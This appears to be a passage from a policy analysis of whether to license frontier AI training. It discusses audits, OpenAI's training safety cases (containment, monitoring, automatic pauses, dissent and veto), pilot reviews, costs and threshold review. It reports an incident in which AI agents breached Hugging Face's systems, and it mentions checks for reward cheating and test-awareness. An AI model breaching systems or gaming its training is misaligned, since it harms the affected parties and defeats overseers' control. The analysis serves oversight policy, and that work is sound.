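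Audits could show whether it is time for the last stage, licensing. Auditors would visit every developer above the threshold and ask whether monitoring covered every run that used tools, and how long after the first sign of trouble someone with the power to stop the run heard about it. At OpenAI, more than seven weeks passed between the observations in late May and the alert on 19 July. A licence would have less to add if compulsory standards reduced such delays to hours, but the case for one would be much stronger if developers kept training with faults they knew about and simply paid the fines.

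The agency could also argue that some harm would be over before any inspector arrived. The July breach partly supports this, since the agents needed only days to get deep into Hugging Face's systems. But a licence granted months earlier would not have stopped them either. A licence would help with fast-moving incidents only if it carried continuing conditions, such as a duty to pause when a serious alarm goes unanswered.

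Courts may also fill some of the gap. According to thezvi, Florida's attorney general asked a court in September for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties approve its guardrails. If the court agreed, OpenAI would in effect need a licence that its competitors did not.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, which call for safety documentation before frontier reinforcement learning continues, are the most detailed published account of what an applicant might have to submit. The fullest summary comes from a Chinese financial news site, in an article by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The documentation has three technical parts:

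- **Alignment training:** the team checks datasets and scoring for flaws that reward cheating, and tracks whether the model notices that it is being tested.
- **Containment:** engineers secure both the test environment and the systems that host it, attack them repeatedly to find weaknesses, and keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring:** automated systems look for known kinds of misbehaviour, and a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

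A colleague outside the training team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent that the team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims, and OpenAI promises to publish its findings after investigating serious incidents.

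The written dissent is the most useful idea here for a regulator. It could help supply the link between evidence and claim that Feakins and colleagues found missing. An official who reads the original argument, the dissent and the reply can see what the company's staff disagree about.

The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and not to deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A licence based on total compute would also cover pre-training. Thezvi broadly welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. A regulator should adopt that suggestion, because failed attempts are more common than successful ones and harm nobody.

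OpenAI had said by 18 November that it had introduced safety cases. If it keeps using them, it will build up a record of arguments, dissents and vetoes. Frequent vetoes for good reasons would weaken the case for a licence by showing that internal review can stop a bad run, though they wouldn't show that other companies would do the same. If leaders never used the veto and incidents continued, that would strengthen the case for a licence and for giving outside reviewers the veto. The agency should therefore ask every large developer for these records before it asks Congress to require a licence.

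### Effect: would officials catch what developers miss?

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That suggests a licence with the right conditions might have prevented the attack. But OpenAI improved the system using what it learned from the attack, so the system was bound to do well on that case. The agency would need evidence from cases its reviewers had not already studied.

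A pilot could provide it. For a year, developers would submit plans for large runs and officials would review them as if they could refuse permission, without having the power to do so. Three measurements would be especially useful:

- How often officials found a serious fault that the developer had missed. If they reviewed 20 plans and found such faults in four, the rate would be 20%.
- How often two teams reached the same decision on the same plan. If they often disagreed, a developer's chance of a licence would depend on which team it got.
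- How many deliberately planted faults they found, which would help to explain a high approval rate.

The reviewers could also test officials on past training runs whose outcomes the officials do not know. The officials would read the file on a run as it stood before training, then receive the later warnings in order, and say at each point whether they would stop the run. The May records from OpenAI would be a good test, mixed with files from runs that ended well so that nobody could pass by always choosing to stop.

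Developers with the weakest safeguards are the least likely to volunteer for a pilot. Congress could make participation compulsory, as S. 2938 does for testing, while leaving developers free to start training. Even a compulsory pilot would measure only the faults found, and someone would still have to judge how much of the risk each fault carried. The 20% rate above is therefore not the same as the 20% used for r in the break-even calculation.

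The agency may not yet be able to run such a pilot. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a framework OpenAI had put to policymakers, concluded that most of what the framework needed to work did not exist, including measurement methods, threshold definitions and institutions to do the assessing. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. Its standards could help reviewers, but a body founded by three leading developers should not decide whether their competitors may train models.

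### Cost: paperwork, delay and lost competition

Belfield expected compliance to cost a small fraction of what developers spend on a frontier model. He gives no figures, but that seems right for writing the application, since companies already plan large runs carefully. Safeguards can cost more than the application. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the inference compute it monitors (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026), and the company reports significant costs and delays from tighter security. Much of this spending would be sensible without a licence, so the agency should count only the added spending as a cost of licensing.

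Delay could easily be the largest part of C. If an idle computing cluster cost $5 million a day (another invented figure), a ten-day wait would account for the whole $50 million assumed for C. But a three-month review might cost almost nothing if it ran while engineers were still preparing the cluster. The agency should record how long chips stood idle because of a review, since the time from application to decision could overstate or understate the cost of delay.

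The public also loses out when useful models arrive late. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Pachocki said the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI systems. He added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. The agency could test the argument by asking how many software flaws defenders had fixed with the newest models, and whether older models could have found the same flaws.

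Effects on competition would take longer to appear. The agency could count the companies planning their first run above 10^26 FLOP before and after licensing began, and ask those that gave up why. It should also look for runs that cluster just below the threshold. If developers planned 4 runs between 9 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP in the year before licensing began and 15 in the year after, some probably shrank their runs to avoid needing a licence.

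Companies' threats to relocate are weak evidence that licensing would drive training abroad, because companies have an obvious reason to make them. Better evidence would be a training run that a developer had already notified in the United States and then carried out abroad. The developer might still have moved the run for another reason, such as cheaper electricity, so the agency should compare the run's location with where the same company trained models too small to need a licence.

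### A review that could change the answer

Congress should build the review into the statute that creates the licence. From the first day, notification and incident reports would cover runs both above and well below 10^26 FLOP. Before each licensed run, the developer and the official would separately record the abilities they expected and the probability of a serious incident. Reviewers could later score each probability by squaring the difference between it and the outcome, counting an incident as 1 and no incident as 0. A forecast of 10% would score 0.01 if no incident occurred and 0.81 if one did, so a lower average is better. If officials scored no better than someone who gave every run the same probability, their judgement would be adding little.

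An independent body would check the threshold every six months and publish a full review two years after the first licence. The licence would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. Two years is enough to learn a good deal about the agency but far too short to estimate the risk of catastrophe. Suppose officials review 40 runs in that time and find a serious fault that the developer missed in eight. The rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 36%. If none of the same 40 runs ends in disaster, the rule of three gives only an upper bound of about 7.5% on the risk per run.

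The statute should also say what evidence would justify each decision.

| Decision | What the review would have to find |
|---|---|
| Raise the threshold | Outside testers found no dangerous abilities in models from the runs to be exempted, those runs caused no serious incidents in testing or internal use, and notification would still cover them |
| Lower the threshold | Models trained below it have shown abilities or behaviour at least as dangerous as those that justified the licence |
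| End the licence | Lighter rules would give much the same protection, or the licence costs more than the harm it prevents |
| Keep the licence but change the agency | The danger remains, but officials miss planted faults, disagree with one another or take too long |

Anyone proposing a change to the threshold would have to supply the evidence for it. Growth in the largest training runs would not be enough to justify raising it. Two years without an incident would be too short a record to justify ending the licence, because by the rule of three it is still consistent with a high rate of incidents. To keep the licence, the agency would have to show what faults it had found, what changes developers had made and what the reviews had cost. The size of a possible disaster would not be sufficient grounds on its own.

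Congress might miss the deadline, as it has repeatedly failed to settle the rules for space passengers. If it did, the licensing requirement should lapse and be replaced by compulsory notification, monitoring and incident reporting. Developers could then train without permission, but officials would still have the records they needed to request that licensing be reinstated.
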